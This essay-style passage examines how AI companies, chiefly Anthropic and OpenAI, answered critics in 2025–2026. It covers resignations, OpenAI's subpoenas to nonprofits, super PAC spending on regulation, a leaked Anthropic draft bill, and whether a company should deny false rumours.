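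In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he expected that a company racing to stay ahead of its competitors would eventually cut corners on safety, though he had not seen Anthropic do so. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making its technology sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have been a reason to discount his criticism of Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI as well.

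Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither company immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment. Two of Anthropic's research leads gave the most informative replies. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously people at the company took the risk of extinction. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

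Both men answered the criticism in these replies, mostly by conceding it. The replies also reflect well on Anthropic, since few tobacco scientists could have written anything similar and kept their jobs. But neither man could say what the company would do about the race. Amodei addressed that later that week by calling for an industry-wide slowdown, though the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon prompted him to do so.

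The warning had a quicker effect in Washington. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) describes lawmakers "jolted awake" by it while Congress was still away.

People had learned much less from an earlier, vaguer resignation. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February, he wrote in a letter that the world was in danger from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He made no specific charge for Anthropic to answer. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) describes how commentators studied the letter and guessed that he had left because of compromises on safety.

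### Subpoenas to nonprofit groups

OpenAI used much stronger measures against some outside critics, serving them with subpoenas, or legal demands for documents. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served one on Nathan Calvin at his home. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that was campaigning for California's Senate Bill 53. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI.

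The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. OpenAI (2025) had filed counterclaims in April, calling Musk's offer to buy its assets a "fake takeover bid" and asking the court to restrain him from further attacks. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was secretly funding its critics.

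The text of the demand to Encode, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces in full, contains nine requests. Six concern Musk, his associates or attempts to buy OpenAI, and some of these also name Meta and the Future of Life Institute. The other three go further:

- documents showing all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it
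- all documents and communications about Senate Bill 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

Calvin published his account on 10 October, after the governor had signed the bill. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people who wanted to regulate the company. He wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode objected to the request and handed over nothing.

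OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied the same day. He said Encode had joined a lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, that subpoenas were routine in such cases, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. OpenAI's law firm told him it had called Calvin to arrange a time, and that deputies often deliver legal papers as a second job. Kwon later added that lawyers usually begin by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

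Kwon's explanation fits the six requests about Musk. The demand for a list of funders is also understandable, because someone hiding a donation might route it through a third party. It is much harder to explain why OpenAI needed every message about Senate Bill 53 to find out whether Musk had paid for any of them. The same request already asked about Musk's involvement with the bill, and OpenAI could have stopped there. Lawyers may well narrow such demands later, but a three-person organisation has to pay someone to negotiate.

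Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose the bill is also generous to the company. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI sent the governor's office a letter asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international code. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the main requirements, while the company described it as harmonising the bill with other standards. Readers can judge this disagreement from the letter without knowing who funds Encode.

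Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, had a stronger complaint, because his group had taken no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI also demanded his documents about its governance and investors, which he said amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Kwon said the Midas Project was newly formed and had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk, which raised questions about coordination, though people can want the same outcome for different reasons.

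Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made the sharpest public rebuke from inside the company. He said he was possibly risking his whole career before urging OpenAI not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The subpoenas probably did not silence anyone for long. Calvin kept quiet for two months, but he says this was to keep attention on the bill, which passed. The subpoenas are most likely to deter people who had never criticised OpenAI, and nobody can count them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas, together with the OpenAI Foundation's close ties to the company, have unsettled leaders of other nonprofits.

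### Money for and against regulation

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks took opposite sides on regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the total funds of both networks. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Meta's separate committees.

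| Committee or network | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | $125m, including $25m each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25m from Brockman and his wife |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $80m, half of it from Anthropic |
| Meta's committees | Favourable results in state elections | $65m, of which Meta later took back $25m |

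Leading the Future copied a strategy that cryptocurrency companies had used in 2024. It planned advertisements about subjects that move voters, such as immigration and the economy, even if the advertisements never mentioned AI. Such advertising is an effective way to defeat critics without answering their arguments.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which draws on election records, puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher,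 who had also campaigned on AI safety.

His supporters outspent his opponents, so money cannot fully explain his defeat, and the industry gained little from the winner's views. But such a campaign can also be aimed at other legislators, who may hesitate to write a bill like the RAISE Act if they expect $8 million to be spent against them. Senator Sanders made this complaint in June, after meeting Altman.

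Both networks were more cautious by the general election. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, perhaps more because Republicans did badly overall than because of AI. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

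In a June statement, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that Brockman and his wife were acting in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was among those who advised on creating the network, and that the statement left this out. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called the statement a lie. Everything in it may be accurate, but Lehane's role is relevant to judging how separate the company and the network are. One critic within OpenAI, a researcher, was still pleased that staff could now show congressional offices a written statement that no outside group spoke for the company.

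Anthropic's separation of its gifts from election spending has a similar weakness. Anthropic (2026) says that its two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any election. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge. The restriction does limit how Anthropic's money is spent, but an organisation that no longer needs to raise money for its educational work can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

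Altman defended this kind of spending in general when he visited Congress in June. He said that if competitors use money against OpenAI, "we have to be able to fight back", though he would rather see money leave politics altogether (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*). Anthropic could make the same argument about Leading the Future, which had started first. So each company's spending gives the other a reason to spend more, and neither has to persuade anyone that its policy is right.

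### The bill that Anthropic showed to a few offices

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises it. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would regularly examine companies and their most powerful models. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to stop the model. The risk would have to involve biological weapons, a cyberattack or loss of control, and meet Senate Bill 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. No other part of the government could suspend a model, and the law would override some state laws.

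Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had published as a framework in June and had advocated since. It declined to tell Bloomberg how widely it had circulated the draft, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

Safety advocates raised several objections to the bill within days. In Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), Calvin objected that a judge would have to weigh the harm to a developer of stopping its model, but not the harm to the public of leaving it running. He thought the bill would protect people less than existing law does. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote Senate Bill 53, questioned whether the federal bill met Anthropic's own condition that a federal law should replace state laws only if it was at least as strong as the company's framework.

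Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder about Anthropic's draft bill. Quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went beyond what other leading developers had offered, though it was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act already before the House. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they feared a president would abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

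On 18 October Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the main criticisms. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 deaths. He defended the need for a judge, because the power to stop a model could be abused, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also pointed out that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi acknowledged that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals, but thought Cimino had missed the central objection, which was that Anthropic had offered Congress a weak compromise as its opening position.

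Cimino's reply is one of the better examples of a company answering its critics because it explains what Anthropic conceded, what it did not, and why. But Anthropic wrote it only because someone gave the draft to a journalist. Companies often show legislators early drafts in private, and Cimino said the aim was to get feedback, but the feedback that changed Anthropic's position came from people who had not been chosen to see the draft.

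### OpenAI's communications under Chris Lehane

Lehane, a veteran political strategist, has tried to change the tone of the public argument as well as the law. In April 2026 OpenAI published an industrial policy paper that suggested a four-day working week and a public fund that would invest in AI and pay out to citizens. The same month it bought TBPN, a podcast known for its enthusiasm about technology companies, and placed it under Lehane. Mint reports both moves, and also that Anthropic launched an in-house think tank to study questions such as AI's effect on jobs.

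Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, which advocates regulation, told the same reporters that companies could no longer oppose every rule and so were putting themselves "in the driver's seat." An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company wanted to bring real solutions to the discussion. Both descriptions could be accurate. Anyone can read the paper and argue with it, and a public wealth fund would cost AI companies money. But Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) doubts that Congress, which has repeatedly failed to pass laws on privacy and social media, will adopt such sweeping plans. If it doesn't, the companies lose very little by proposing them.

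OpenAI's purchase of the podcast TBPN raises a different worry, which is that its presenters may avoid inviting critics without being told to. They now work for the executive responsible for the company's reputation and can guess what he would prefer. Researchers at an in-house think tank face much the same problem when their findings reflect badly on the company that funds them. Listeners do know who owns TBPN, so they can allow for its bias, which readers of the reports that tobacco companies ghost-wrote could not do.

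After the attack on Altman's home that April, Lehane said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reports that Lehane criticised both people who promise a life of leisure and those he calls doomers, and wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for families. It is fair to ask people not to incite violence, but calling critics "doomers" gives no reason to think their criticism is false. Five months later, Altman himself gave a dark warning.

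### Replies on the merits, and how the companies compare

OpenAI gave a more useful reply in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused it of breaking Senate Bill 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own published safety plan required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and that this one had shown no such ability in tests or in the judgement of its internal experts. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy measures. Because OpenAI disclosed this, critics knew which part of its defence to challenge. Calvin was unpersuaded, and thought the company should have admitted that it had not followed its plan.

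Anthropic's Fable 5 model had been giving some users a weaker service without telling them when their requests raised national security concerns. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, after criticism in June, the company agreed to notify these users but kept the restriction.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in public. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts AI safety bill, while OpenAI wrote to legislators to object and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

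Google DeepMind tends to answer briefly. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It had earlier said it considered the first release experimental, although the public could already use it. Google's best-known conflict with an internal critic came in 2020, when the researcher Timnit Gebru left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

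Meta has used a non-disparagement clause more aggressively than OpenAI is known to have. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting her memoir about the company. Meta called the memoir false and defamatory. The book, which is only partly about AI, became a bestseller.

xAI has done some of both. An engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased model below some of OpenAI's or lose his job, and he resigned. That July, after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler, xAI apologised, traced the behaviour to a change in the chatbot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours, and published the new instructions.

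On this evidence, OpenAI has put the most pressure on outside critics, and Anthropic's staff have the most visible freedom to agree with them. The comparison is rough because a lawsuit and employees who spoke out have revealed far more about OpenAI than about Google. Anthropic has also faced fewer campaigners who wanted to block its plans, so its tolerance of critics has been tested less.

### When a reply makes things worse

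A company that wants to answer honestly still has reasons to hesitate. Suppose a false rumour spreads that a microbe has escaped from the invented laboratory. In a city of 500,000, only 1,000 people have heard it, and half of them believe it. Suppose also that if the laboratory denies the rumour to the whole city, nine in ten believers are convinced, but one in 100 of the people hearing about it for the first time suspects a cover-up. The denial would raise the number of believers from 500 to about 5,000. If 200,000 people had already heard the rumour, the same denial would cut the number of believers from 100,000 to 13,000.

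Silence can therefore be sensible while few people have heard a false charge, but Coxon's posts had already reached 100 million people, so that reason did not apply. Lawyers may also have advised Anthropic and OpenAI not to comment, which they could do without believing that Coxon was right. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and American law restricts what a company may say publicly around such a sale. A hasty statement about safety could also become evidence in a lawsuit, or breach California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

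Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is silent because it is protecting itself from a baseless lawsuit or because it has no good answer. If the company responds only when it can prove an accusation false, people will soon take every "no comment" as an admission.
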